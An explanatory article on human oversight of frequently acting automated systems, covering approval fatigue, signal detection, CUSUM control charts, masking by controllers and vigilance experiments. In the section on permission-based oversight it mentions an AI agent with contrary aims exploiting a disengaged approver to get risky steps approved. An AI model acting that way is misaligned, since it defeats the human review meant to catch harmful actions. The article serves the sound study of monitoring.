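# Human oversight of automated systems that act frequently

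## What it means to supervise a system that acts all the time

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots and plant operators have done this for decades, and with the spread of artificial intelligence many more people now do it, including software developers and job centre staff. Many automated systems act hundreds or thousands of times a day, and almost none of their actions looks important by itself. Oversight is easiest to picture when there is one important decision, such as a diagnosis, that a person can examine before it takes effect.

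An airliner in cruise trims itself. A motor tilts the horizontal tail by a fraction of a degree to keep the nose level, and on a Boeing 737 the pilots see a wheel between their seats turn briefly and stop. In a hospital, a doctor orders a drug, and the prescribing software interrupts with an on-screen warning that it may react with another drug the patient takes. The doctor either cancels the order or dismisses the warning. A coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs software for its user, runs a command to test the file it has just changed. The developer sees a line of text scroll past, or a request for permission.

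Each of these is an intervention, one action that an automated system takes on its own. The intervention rate is the number of interventions in a fixed period, and an intervention's direction is the way it pushes (nose up or nose down, more insulin or less). The pilot, the doctor and the developer all see interventions one at a time. The turning wheel doesn't show how often it has turned in the past hour, and the warning box doesn't show how many such boxes the hospital's doctors closed that week.

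### What oversight is for

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires someone to hold the role, monitor the system, and act when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In their view, oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) takes a similar line and reserves "meaningful" for human involvement that improves the system's decisions, so a person's presence alone is not enough under either account.

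*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Baum and colleagues, lists what a person needs to oversee a system effectively: sufficient control over the system and its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds agency as a separate condition, because an override button is of little use to someone who is afraid to press it. Its example is Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to overrule the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

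A deeper objection is that organisations often install an automated system because they expect it to outperform the human expert, and then appoint the same imperfect humans to catch its errors, as Sterz and colleagues observe. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this difficulty in a 1983 paper on industrial control, which the EDPS quotes at length. She argued that an operator cannot check in real time that a computer follows its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions are acceptable. She called the monitor's task impossible. Sterz and colleagues do cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, so the objection is not decisive. The more general judgement Bainbridge described is especially relevant to a system that acts all the time, because a person who could never verify each trim movement might still notice that there have been too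 many of them, all in one direction.

It is hard to establish whether a particular oversight arrangement works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and slow, expensive experiments in the many settings where people oversee AI.

### Watching, reading reports, giving permission

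Attempts to grade how work is divided between person and machine go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Lawyers and engineers now often speak of a human "in the loop", who approves an output before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and can step in. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report both terms from a 2025 seminar. When a system acts frequently, it helps to split the second role, because watching the system live is a different task from reading its records afterwards.

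When a system acts and a person watches, as with aircraft trim, the person must sustain their attention, which people do badly. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, recommends that nobody do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time, because laboratory studies had found that monitoring got worse within that time when people had other tasks to do. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Frequent harmless actions presumably add to this problem, since each one gives the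 supervisor another reason to stop watching.

When a system acts first and reports afterwards, the person supervising it need not be present, and harm may be complete before anyone reads the report. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) places this kind of arrangement at the top of its five levels. The user is an "observer" who can read activity logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch. A log of 1,000 lines is no easier to supervise than 1,000 live events, so much depends on whether somebody analyses the entries together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which a developer examines the system's behaviour over many cases and may retrain it. Systemic oversight can reveal a change that no individual radiologist could see, but it may not satisfy the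 law by itself. At Langer and colleagues' seminar, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg interpreted the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight of high-risk systems during use, by a person able to stop the system or override its output.

When a system asks before acting, the person can prevent the harm altogether, but reviewing requests takes time. A reviewer who answers 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other duties. Scrutiny tends to decline as requests accumulate, a pattern called approval fatigue, and Feng and colleagues warn that approval can become rubber-stamping. In their scheme, the agent therefore asks the "approver" only about obstacles it cannot resolve and about consequential actions. This reduces the number of requests, but the safeguard then depends on the rule that separates consequential actions from trivial ones, and they concede that separating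 them may be difficult. They also raise the possibility that an agent with aims contrary to the user's could exploit a disengaged approver to get risky steps approved. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts all five of Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

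Real systems mix these arrangements. The hospital's software interrupts the doctor without permission, waits for an answer, and keeps a log that another department may not read.

### How a frequent system goes wrong

An intervention can be faulty in four ways, and they leave different traces in a count.

| Malfunction | Example | Likely trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted action: the system acts when it should not | Trim pushes the nose down when the aircraft needs no correction | The intervention rate rises |
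| Missing action: the system fails to act when it should | Prescribing software gives no warning about a dangerous pair of drugs | The rate falls, or one type of intervention vanishes |
| Wrong direction | A pump gives more insulin when blood sugar is already low | The rate may hold steady while the balance of increases and decreases shifts |
| Wrong size | A coding agent deletes a whole folder to remove one file | Rate and direction may both look normal |

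A system's failure to act is especially hard for a human supervisor to catch, because there is no event to notice. A doctor who gets no warning will normally assume that the prescription is safe. The FAA standard addresses a version of this problem by recommending that automation that runs for long periods without incident show that it is still monitoring.

People may not be more likely to correct an automated system when its errors are large. In the experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an automated system's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest, and when they did adjust, they moved the badly wrong estimates by less. The difference in rates is small, and correcting estimates is very different from flying an aircraft, but the result is a concern for anyone who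 relies on people to step in when a system makes a serious error.

Malfunctions also differ in how quickly they develop. A sudden fault, such as a failed sensor, produces a clear difference between earlier and later records. Drift is a gradual change in how a system behaves, such as a decline in a model's accuracy as its patients come to differ from those in its training data. Each day resembles the day before, so a supervisor who judges what is normal by recent experience may have no distinct baseline for comparison. Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs appear only in aggregate data.

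Automatic correction can make this worse through masking, in which the system hides a fault by keeping the result normal until it can correct no further. For example, an autopilot can hold the wings level against a growing fuel imbalance until it reaches the limit of its authority. Until then, the crew can detect the problem from the autopilot's corrections, which keep growing in the same direction, but not from the flight path.

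### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes the task of picking out a few real signals from a background that resembles them. A reviewer who flags a faulty intervention scores a hit, and one who lets it pass makes a miss. Flagging a sound intervention is a false alarm. These outcomes depend on two separate properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty interventions from sound ones. The threshold is how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for errors in AI output, and call the tendency to report an error response bias. A manager who tells staff to "be more careful" may only lower their threshold, so that they catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling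 the two apart.

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 interventions a day and that one in 1,000 is faulty. This share is the prevalence of faults. The reviewer is good: she catches 90% of the faulty interventions and wrongly flags only 2% of the sound ones. On an average day she produces

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true flags
- 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false flags

So there are about 20 false flags for every true one, and any given flag has roughly a 4% chance of being right. Most of her flags are wrong because sound interventions outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, not because she lacks skill. Her small error rate on the sound interventions produces far more flags than her high success rate on the faulty ones. The same arithmetic applies if the reviewer is software. The FAA standard notes that when an event is improbable, even a very sensitive warning system will inevitably give false alarms, and that people who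 learn to expect them ignore the system or turn it off.

She could raise her threshold for flagging an intervention. In the textbook model, the evidence for sound and for faulty interventions follows two bell curves of equal width. With her figures, the centres of the curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, which is excellent sensitivity. If she raises the threshold until half of her flags are correct, she troubles her colleagues about once a day, but the share of faults she catches drops from 90% to about 52%.

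If the system deteriorated until one intervention in 100 was faulty, ten times as many as before, her flags would rise from about 21 a day to about 29. A colleague who receives them would see a somewhat busier day. Even skilled case-by-case review can reveal little about whether the system as a whole has changed.

### The time budget

Noticing is only useful if it comes early enough. The time budget is the time from the start of a malfunction to harm that nobody can undo, and a chain of events has to fit inside it:

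onset → first sign → recognition → diagnosis → decision → effect

The first sign is the first observable trace of the malfunction. Recognition is when a person realizes that something is wrong, diagnosis is working out what, and the effect comes when the chosen remedy starts to work. The detection delay is the time from onset to the first warning or to human recognition. The FAA standard similarly divides fault management into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. According to the standard, a person who monitors only one critical function can respond to a malfunction within a second, but someone busy with another task takes several seconds, and the system may fail in that time.

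With slower systems, waiting for evidence can use up most of the budget. The system in the example acts every 86 seconds if it runs around the clock. After its fault rate rises to one in 100, the next faulty intervention comes after 2.4 hours on average, and the reviewer flags one after about 2 hours 40 minutes, even if she reads every action as it happens. By then she will also have raised about two false flags, so the first true one gives her little reason to think that anything has changed. A system that acts a hundred times as often would produce the same evidence in under two minutes, but it would also do damage faster, and no reviewer could read its actions one by one.

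Can the people who supervise such a system notice a change in its familiar behaviour before the time budget runs out? And can a count of its interventions that also records their direction show the change before the supervisors would notice it themselves?

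## How counts and direction can reveal a malfunction: the statistics

A count can reveal a change only if the change is large compared with the count's ordinary variation. Manufacturers faced this problem in the 1920s, when they wanted to use routine measurements to tell whether a production process had gone wrong. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the two oldest methods for detecting a change to industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart's rule raised an alarm whenever the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. E. S. Page later proposed accumulating past deviations, because a rule that uses only the latest measurement can be very slow to detect a small change.

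Both methods analyze a system's interventions. For example, a system might act 100 times a day on average, with half of its interventions upward and half downward. These might be small adjustments to a temperature, a dose or the angle of an aircraft's tail.

### A chart of daily counts

If the interventions occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day's count lies from the average, is the square root of the mean. Here it is √100 = 10. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a lecture on quality control, sets the limits of a control chart for counts at

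mean ± 3 × √mean = 100 ± 30

A supervisor plots each day's count and treats any count below 70 or above 130 as an alarm. If the counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 0.27% of days fall outside these limits by chance, or one false alarm every 370 days on average.

Suppose a malfunction raises the rate to 110 a day. The system now acts about every 13 minutes instead of every 14, and nobody watching it is likely to notice. The chart is also slow to detect the change. The new average is one standard deviation above the old one but two below the upper limit, so each day has only a 2.3% chance of producing an alarm, and the average wait for one is 1 / 0.0228 ≈ 44 days. Half of such malfunctions would set off an alarm within 30 days, but one in ten would continue for 100 days or more without one.

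This calculation treats the Poisson count as normally distributed and keeps the standard deviation at 10 after the rise. The exact Poisson distribution gives about 36 days, with a false alarm about every 420 days. The approximation is good enough for planning at daily counts this high, but it gets less accurate as they fall.

A supervisor may see the change sooner in the pattern of the points. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control chart rules, gives an example in which a moderate, lasting shift appears as 13 points in a row below the centre line. A rule that flags long runs makes the chart more sensitive but also causes more false alarms.

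### Adding up small deviations

Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

Here x(t) is the count on day t, and k is the reference value, halfway between the normal rate and the rate the supervisor wants to detect. If those rates are 100 and 110 a day, k is 105. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h, here 50. Published tables give k and h in standard deviations, with k measured from the normal mean. In those units, k = 0.5 and h = 5.

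*Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), explains why the formula needs both the subtraction and the zero. A plain sum of deviations from 100 would wander further from zero over time even if the system were sound. Subtracting 105 instead of 100 makes the total lose 5 a day on average while the system is sound, and the reset to zero stops old, reassuring evidence from offsetting new evidence of a fault. After the rate rises to 110, the total gains 5 a day on average, so it reaches 50 in about 10 days.

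Nine days after such a malfunction might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 112 | 103 | 118 | 99 | 121 | 109 | 115 | 110 | 117 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 5 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 32 | 42 | 47 | 59 |

No daily count comes near 130, and one is below the old average, but the CUSUM passes its limit on day 9. A mirror-image sum, which adds up shortfalls below 95, detects a fall in the rate. Supervisors need it to notice when the system fails to take actions it should.

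A formula by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas reproduces, puts the average delay at 10.3 days. It also gives one false alarm every 469 days when both sums run together. The software company JMP publishes a table of such averages in *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, and the figures agree closely:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart, average days to alarm | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5), average days to alarm |
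|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the simple chart and gives fewer false alarms. The simple chart is faster only for shifts larger than about 2.5 standard deviations, so many users run both.

### What direction adds

A malfunction can turn interventions around without adding any. If the total stays at 100 a day but 60 of them are upward, neither method shows anything when applied to the total. The supervisor has to chart the upward share, whose limits are

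p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the normal share and n the day's total. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* starts from the same formula to follow the percentage of positive tests. With p = 50% and n = 100, one standard deviation is 5 percentage points and the limits are 35% and 65%. A share of 60% is a shift of two standard deviations, which the chart detects in about 6 days and a CUSUM in about 4. The exact binomial distribution puts the chart's delay nearer 8 days.

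For this fault, charting the share works better than charting a simple count of upward interventions. The count rises from 50 to 60, but it also varies with how busy the system is, and its control chart needs about 18 days to detect the fault. The simple count is better for a fault that adds upward interventions to the normal ones. The next table applies the same approximation to three faults, with the control chart's delay first and the CUSUM's second.

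| Change | Chart of the total | Chart of the upward share | Chart of the upward count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 a day, still half upward | 44 / 10 days | no sign | 91 / 19 days |
| 100 a day, 60% upward | no sign | 6 / 4 days | 18 / 6 days |
| 10 extra upward actions (60 up, 50 down) | 44 / 10 days | 49 / 11 days | 18 / 6 days |

A supervisor who doesn't know which fault to expect can run all three charts and accept up to three times as many false alarms.

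### The price of an earlier alarm

Lowering the limit h makes both true and false alarms come sooner. For a one-sided CUSUM and a shift of one standard deviation, Bourazas's formula gives an average delay of 10.5 days if the supervisor accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days, 8.5 days for one every 370 days, and 4.9 days for one every 50 days.

No better formula can remove this trade-off. Halme and Koivunen report a lower bound on the average delay of any detection method, which holds approximately when false alarms are rare:

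delay ≥ ln(γ) / I

In this formula γ is the average time between false alarms, and ln is the natural logarithm. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence of a fault in each observation from the faulty system. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore adds about 5.5 days to the delay when δ is 0.5, 1.4 days when δ is 1, and eight hours when δ is 2. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm interval, provided that observations are independent and the supervisor knows the distributions before and after the change. Knowing both distributions is a strong condition, but *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) derives the same logarithmic growth in delay for data, such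 as a daily share, where the supervisor knows only the range and the normal mean.

The other way to get an earlier alarm is to have more evidence per day, which a frequent system provides. If a system acts 1,000 times a day, a 10% rise amounts to 3.2 standard deviations, and a three-sigma chart detects it in about two days. The same calculation works for any unit of time, so for a system that acts 100 times a minute, the delays of 44 and 10 days become 44 and 10 minutes, though the time budget may have shrunk just as much.

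Rare faults remain hard to detect. In the earlier example, the system makes 1,000 interventions a day, and the prevalence of faults rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Even if the nine extra faulty interventions a day all added to the sound ones instead of replacing some of them, the daily total would rise by only 0.28 standard deviations, and a CUSUM of the total would take more than 100 days to detect the increase.

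### Four hundred charts at once

A hospital's prescribing software may contain hundreds of rules that each produce their own warnings. If the hospital monitors 400 rules with one chart each, and each chart gives a false alarm every 370 days on average, the charts together give 400 / 370 ≈ 1.1 false alarms a day. Staff who investigate about one false alarm a day will probably soon stop investigating.

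Suppose the hospital will tolerate only one false alarm a month from all 400 charts. Each chart may then give one every 12,000 days. For a two-sided CUSUM, this means raising h from about 4.8 standard deviations to 8.2, which lengthens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 days to 17. An ordinary control chart would need limits at 3.9 standard deviations, and its delay would rise from 44 days to about 600. A CUSUM is therefore even more useful when there are many charts.

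Combining the charts helps detect faults that change many rules slightly. If a software update made every rule fire 1% more often, and each rule normally fires 100 times a day, no single chart would show it. The daily total would rise from 40,000 to 40,400, or two standard deviations, and a chart of the total would raise an alarm within a week. If instead one rule stopped firing, its own chart would show that on the first day, while the total would fall by only half a standard deviation. Halme and Koivunen describe a compromise that adds up the CUSUMs of the separate streams, and report that the best method depends on how many streams the change affects.

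A CUSUM can also raise more alarms than the theory predicts. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* (Walker, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) applied a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations to 32 measures of prescribing in 7,578 English general practices. In a single month the method produced an average of 2.7 alerts per practice, or about 20,000 in total. With independent data and an exact baseline, chance alone would produce about 500. Some of the excess must be real change, and the researchers deliberately repeated alerts while a change continued. But they estimated each baseline from only 12 monthly values, which makes false alarms more common. They did not formally assess how useful the alerts were.

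### Masking and the controller's effort

The autopilot that hides a fuel imbalance is one example of masking. The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler feedback system, such as a heated tank whose controller measures the temperature every minute and adjusts the heating in proportion to the error. Engineers call this integral control because the heating reflects the sum of all past errors. Suppose each adjustment removes half of the remaining error, and a broken seal suddenly cools the tank by 8 degrees.

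| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error, degrees | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Extra heating, in degrees of warming | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 |

After five minutes the temperature reading is almost normal, but the extra heating stays near 8 degrees for as long as the seal is broken. *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* (Tsung, 2001) explains that an integral controller's correction stops changing only when the average error is zero, so once the correction settles, it fully offsets the fault. Anyone who monitors only the temperature therefore has a short "window of opportunity" to notice the fault before the error disappears.

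A gradual fault barely shows in the temperature while the controller can still compensate for it. If the tank's seal deteriorates so that the tank loses another 0.1 degrees every minute, the temperature error settles at 0.2 degrees while the extra heating climbs by 0.1 degrees a minute. A heater that can add at most 20 degrees will keep the temperature looking normal for about 200 minutes. Then the temperature starts to fall, because the heater is already at its maximum. If every adjustment is the same size, the number of upward adjustments minus the number of downward ones measures how much the controller is compensating. An automated insulin pump can mask a fault in the same way.

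Good controllers mask disturbances thoroughly. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant in which eight simple controllers each made an adjustment every minute. Disturbances to the feed temperature and steam supply moved the controlled temperatures by at most 0.16 and 0.35 degrees, respectively, before the temperatures returned to their targets.

Tsung also compared control charts of the corrections with control charts of the result. He simulated four processes with controllers designed to minimise the squared error and introduced a sudden shift of two standard deviations into each. In one process, whose ordinary disturbances tended to persist, the corrections took 7.6 periods on average to show the shift and the result took 40.9. In another, whose disturbances tended to reverse from one period to the next, the corrections took 56.2 periods and the result took 2.9. The result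 also showed the shift sooner in the other two processes, by smaller margins. Tsung recommends watching both, since engineers rarely know the process well enough to choose. However, all his shifts were sudden, and a sudden shift is the easiest kind of fault to see in the result. A slow fault, such as the failing seal, is a much stronger case for watching the corrections.

Effort also changes for harmless reasons. A heater works harder in cold weather or when an operator sets a higher temperature. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) criticises conventional monitoring of large plants for confusing faults with normal changes in operating conditions, which causes unnecessary alarms. It proposes modelling how the process changes over time as well as where it settles. Unlike counting, which needs only a log, this requires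 a good model of the plant.

### Busy days and seasons

The 100-a-day example assumes constant demand, but prescribing software gives more warnings when doctors write more prescriptions. The usual adjustment is to chart the rate per unit of work and let the limits vary with the amount of work, as in Iowa State University's formula:

rate ± 3 × √(rate / workload)

If the software normally gives 100 warnings per 1,000 prescriptions, the limits on a day with 1,000 prescriptions are 70 and 130. On a day with 500, they widen to 58 and 142 per 1,000, because the rate varies more in a smaller sample.

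Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, give an example from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes. On an ordinary chart, the children's average long-term blood sugar rose above the upper limit in April 2020, the first month of the Covid-19 lockdown, when the clinic saw far fewer patients than usual. Once the limits took the number of patients into account, that month's average fell within normal variation. With so few patients, a real fault would also be harder to see. Dividing by workload can also hide a fault if the fault changes the workload itself, for example by making doctors enter the same order twice.

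When counts vary with the season, a supervisor needs a forecast to compare them with. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest modelling the expected value of each observation from known sources of variation and charting the difference between the observed and expected values. A supervisor can learn a weekly pattern in a month or two, but a yearly one takes years of records, and the system's software may change several times in that period.

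Even without a seasonal pattern, one busy day often follows another. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 days gives one every 38 days when half of each day's deviation carries over into the next. The standard remedy is again to forecast each day from the previous ones and chart the forecast errors. But Tsung points out that a forecast which keeps adjusting to recent data is mathematically equivalent to a controller that keeps correcting the result. After a lasting change, the forecast errors can therefore shrink back towards zero and hide the fault.

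### Clustered events

One loose sensor may set off a dozen alarms in an hour, and one patient with many prescriptions may produce a dozen warnings. Because such events are not independent, the daily count varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Early detection of new pandemic waves* describes the same effect in daily counts of infections, which spread within households.

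If clustering makes the variance four times as large, the standard deviation in the 100-a-day example is 20 instead of 10. Limits of 70 and 130 then produce a false alarm about once a week. Widening the limits to the correct values of 40 and 160 restores the old false-alarm rate. But the rise to 110 a day is now only half a standard deviation, so it takes 155 days to show on the chart and 38 days on a CUSUM.

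A fourfold excess is realistic. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, an overview of methods for judging hospitals, found an overdispersion factor of 4.39 in audit data from 41 institutions. Several hospitals looked like outliers before correcting for this, but afterwards there was one unfavourable alert and one hospital that did better than expected. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care between 2013 and 2023, needed wider limits in every calendar year.

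Two corrections are common. Laney's method, which the Jordanian study used, estimates from the data how much the points vary and widens the limits to match. A CUSUM can instead use the negative binomial distribution, which allows for extra variation, as in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*. Either way, the supervisor has to decide that the extra variation is normal. If an intermittent fault already affected the baseline data, the wider limits will allow for it.

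### Baselines that move with the drift

Many monitoring systems compare today's count with a recent average, so the baseline updates automatically. Suppose the daily number of interventions drifts up by one every ten days, from 100 to about 136 in a year. The average of the previous 30 days rises too and is never more than about 1.6 interventions behind. That is less than a sixth of a standard deviation, so the chart gives hardly more alarms than it would for a system that was working properly. A CUSUM with its baseline fixed at 100 would normally give an alarm within three months.

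Some disease-surveillance methods leave a gap, called a guard band, between the baseline and the present so that the newest data do not count as normal. *FluBreaks*, which looks for epidemics in Google search data, uses a gap of one week, which works for an outbreak that grows within days. In the example, a one-week gap would increase the lag only from 1.6 interventions to 2.3, so a guard band against slow drift would have to last many months.

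A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. It becomes outdated whenever the hospital opens a ward or the manufacturer improves the software, and someone must then decide to reset it. If they reset it during a drift, the faulty rate becomes the new baseline. Anhøj and colleagues add that control limits are less reliable when they are based on fewer than 20 to 25 observations, so monitoring is also weaker for a period after each reset.

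Comparing a system with its peers avoids some of this. Walker and colleagues charted each practice's percentile among all English practices, which removes a seasonal pattern as long as the others share it. But a practice's percentile can also change because other practices have changed. One local health body rose from the 3rd percentile to the 27th for prescribing an expensive branded contraceptive, largely because others had been switching to the cheaper generic version. For automated systems, the greater danger is that the peers share the fault. If every hospital installs the same faulty update in the same week, each will look normal compared with the others.

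### Faults that leave the counts unchanged

A supervisor can catch interventions of the wrong size, such as the deletion of a whole folder, by also charting the size of each one. Bourazas gives a version of the CUSUM for variability, which can show that a system's adjustments have become more erratic even if their average hasn't changed. Some faults don't appear in any of these measurements. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that a medical prediction model can fail because the relation between patients' data and their illness has changed, even though the data look the same. Monitoring for this requires the true outcomes, which may arrive late.

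Otherwise someone has to examine individual cases, and counting the cases she flags can help reveal a malfunction. When faults became ten times as common in the earlier example, the reviewer's flags rose only from about 21 to about 29 a day. But that increase is 1.7 standard deviations, and a CUSUM of her flags would give an alarm in about 5 days.

That schedule requires her to read all 1,000 interventions. If she reads a random 100 a day, her flags go from about two to about three, and the delay grows to roughly a month. She can do better by choosing which ones to read. Halme and Koivunen describe a policy for an observer who can follow only one of many streams. The observer stays with a stream while its CUSUM is above zero and moves to the next when it returns to zero. Under suitable assumptions, this policy is close to the best possible for such an observer, but a fault in an unread stream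 can't be detected until the observer reaches that stream.

### From alarm to cause

An alarm means that the data have probably changed, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a fault, a new group of patients or a mistake in the log. Feng, Phillips and colleagues treat an alarm as the start of an investigation by clinicians, engineers and statisticians, and propose that hospitals create permanent units to do this work. The direction of the change can narrow the search, because a failed temperature sensor that reads low will cause extra heating, not extra cooling.

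The CUSUM can also be used to estimate when the change began. Bourazas uses the first observation after the sum was last zero, which is day 1 in the nine-day example. An investigator can compare that date with the dates of software updates, repairs and staff changes. The estimate is rough, especially for drift, which has no clear first day. The investigation also takes up some of the time that the early alarm saved.

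## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Most organisations rely on a person to notice when an automated system has gone wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people do this job badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cites early experiments to show that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen the system work well for a long time won't check it properly. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without registering them.

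Taking over is also hard, because manual skill declines without practice and an operator who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Operators who take over in an emergency have no time for this. She also warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure.

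Her paper presented an argument but no new experiments. Psychologists had already tested parts of the argument in the laboratory, and they have tested more of it since.

### Watching for a rare signal

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. Norman Mackworth built a clock with a blank face and a single pointer that moved one step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double steps among the roughly 1,800 steps in each half-hour. In the results, which Mackworth published in 1948, participants missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

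Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline happened within the first hour, which supports Bainbridge's half-hour limit. But participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours, so her word "impossible" is too strong for this task.

One explanation for why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on is that a dull task makes them mindless. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, using two tasks. In the usual kind, participants responded only to the rare signal. In the other, they pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back when the signal came, a routine that should encourage mindlessness. In both tasks, detection declined and participants reported high workload and stress. The researchers concluded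 that sustained attention takes mental effort, which people run short of. If they are right, a tired monitor may be unable to concentrate harder when a manager asks.

Alternatively, the monitor may still see the signals but want more evidence before reporting one. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that researchers had mistaken this increased caution for a loss of sensitivity. Fraulini replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (2017) that the task Thomson and colleagues used was unsuitable for measuring either caution or sensitivity.

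Rare signals make this dispute hard to settle. Suppose a participant in the clock test wrongly reports 0.1% of the ordinary steps, or about 1.8 per half-hour, and his detection rate then falls from 84% to 72%. If he had only raised his threshold, his false alarms would fall to about 0.4 per half-hour. If he had lost sensitivity instead, they could stay at about 1.8. Telling the two explanations apart in one person would take many hours of testing.

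Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel compared how well people detected changes in a system when they steered it by hand and when they watched an autopilot steer it. The task was to follow a moving target on a screen, and at unpredictable moments the system became more sluggish. People noticed the change sooner when they were steering, with only slightly lower accuracy. They could feel that their usual hand movements no longer had the usual effect, whereas when watching they could rely only on what they saw on the screen. In a later experiment, Kessel and Wickens found that people who had practised by steering were also better at detecting changes when they later monitored. Practice at monitoring gave no similar advantage to people who later steered.

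This result supports Bainbridge's claim that taking someone out of the control loop makes them worse at judging it. It also fits the statistical case for monitoring a controller's corrections as well as the outcome, because a person who steers feels the corrections through their hand.

### Monitoring alongside other work

Supervisors usually have other things to do. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks by switching pumps, and watched four gauges for pointers that had shifted from their normal position. Software normally detected and corrected these shifts, but it sometimes failed, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

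Each ten-minute block contained 16 shifts. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The experiment lasted two hours in four sessions, and the software caught none of the shifts in the last 20 minutes.

The two groups performed about equally in the first ten minutes. After that, participants whose software varied in reliability detected significantly more of its failures in every block, and from the fifth block on they detected more than 80%. The detection rate stayed low among participants whose software had constant reliability. They improved when the software failed completely but never caught up with the other group.

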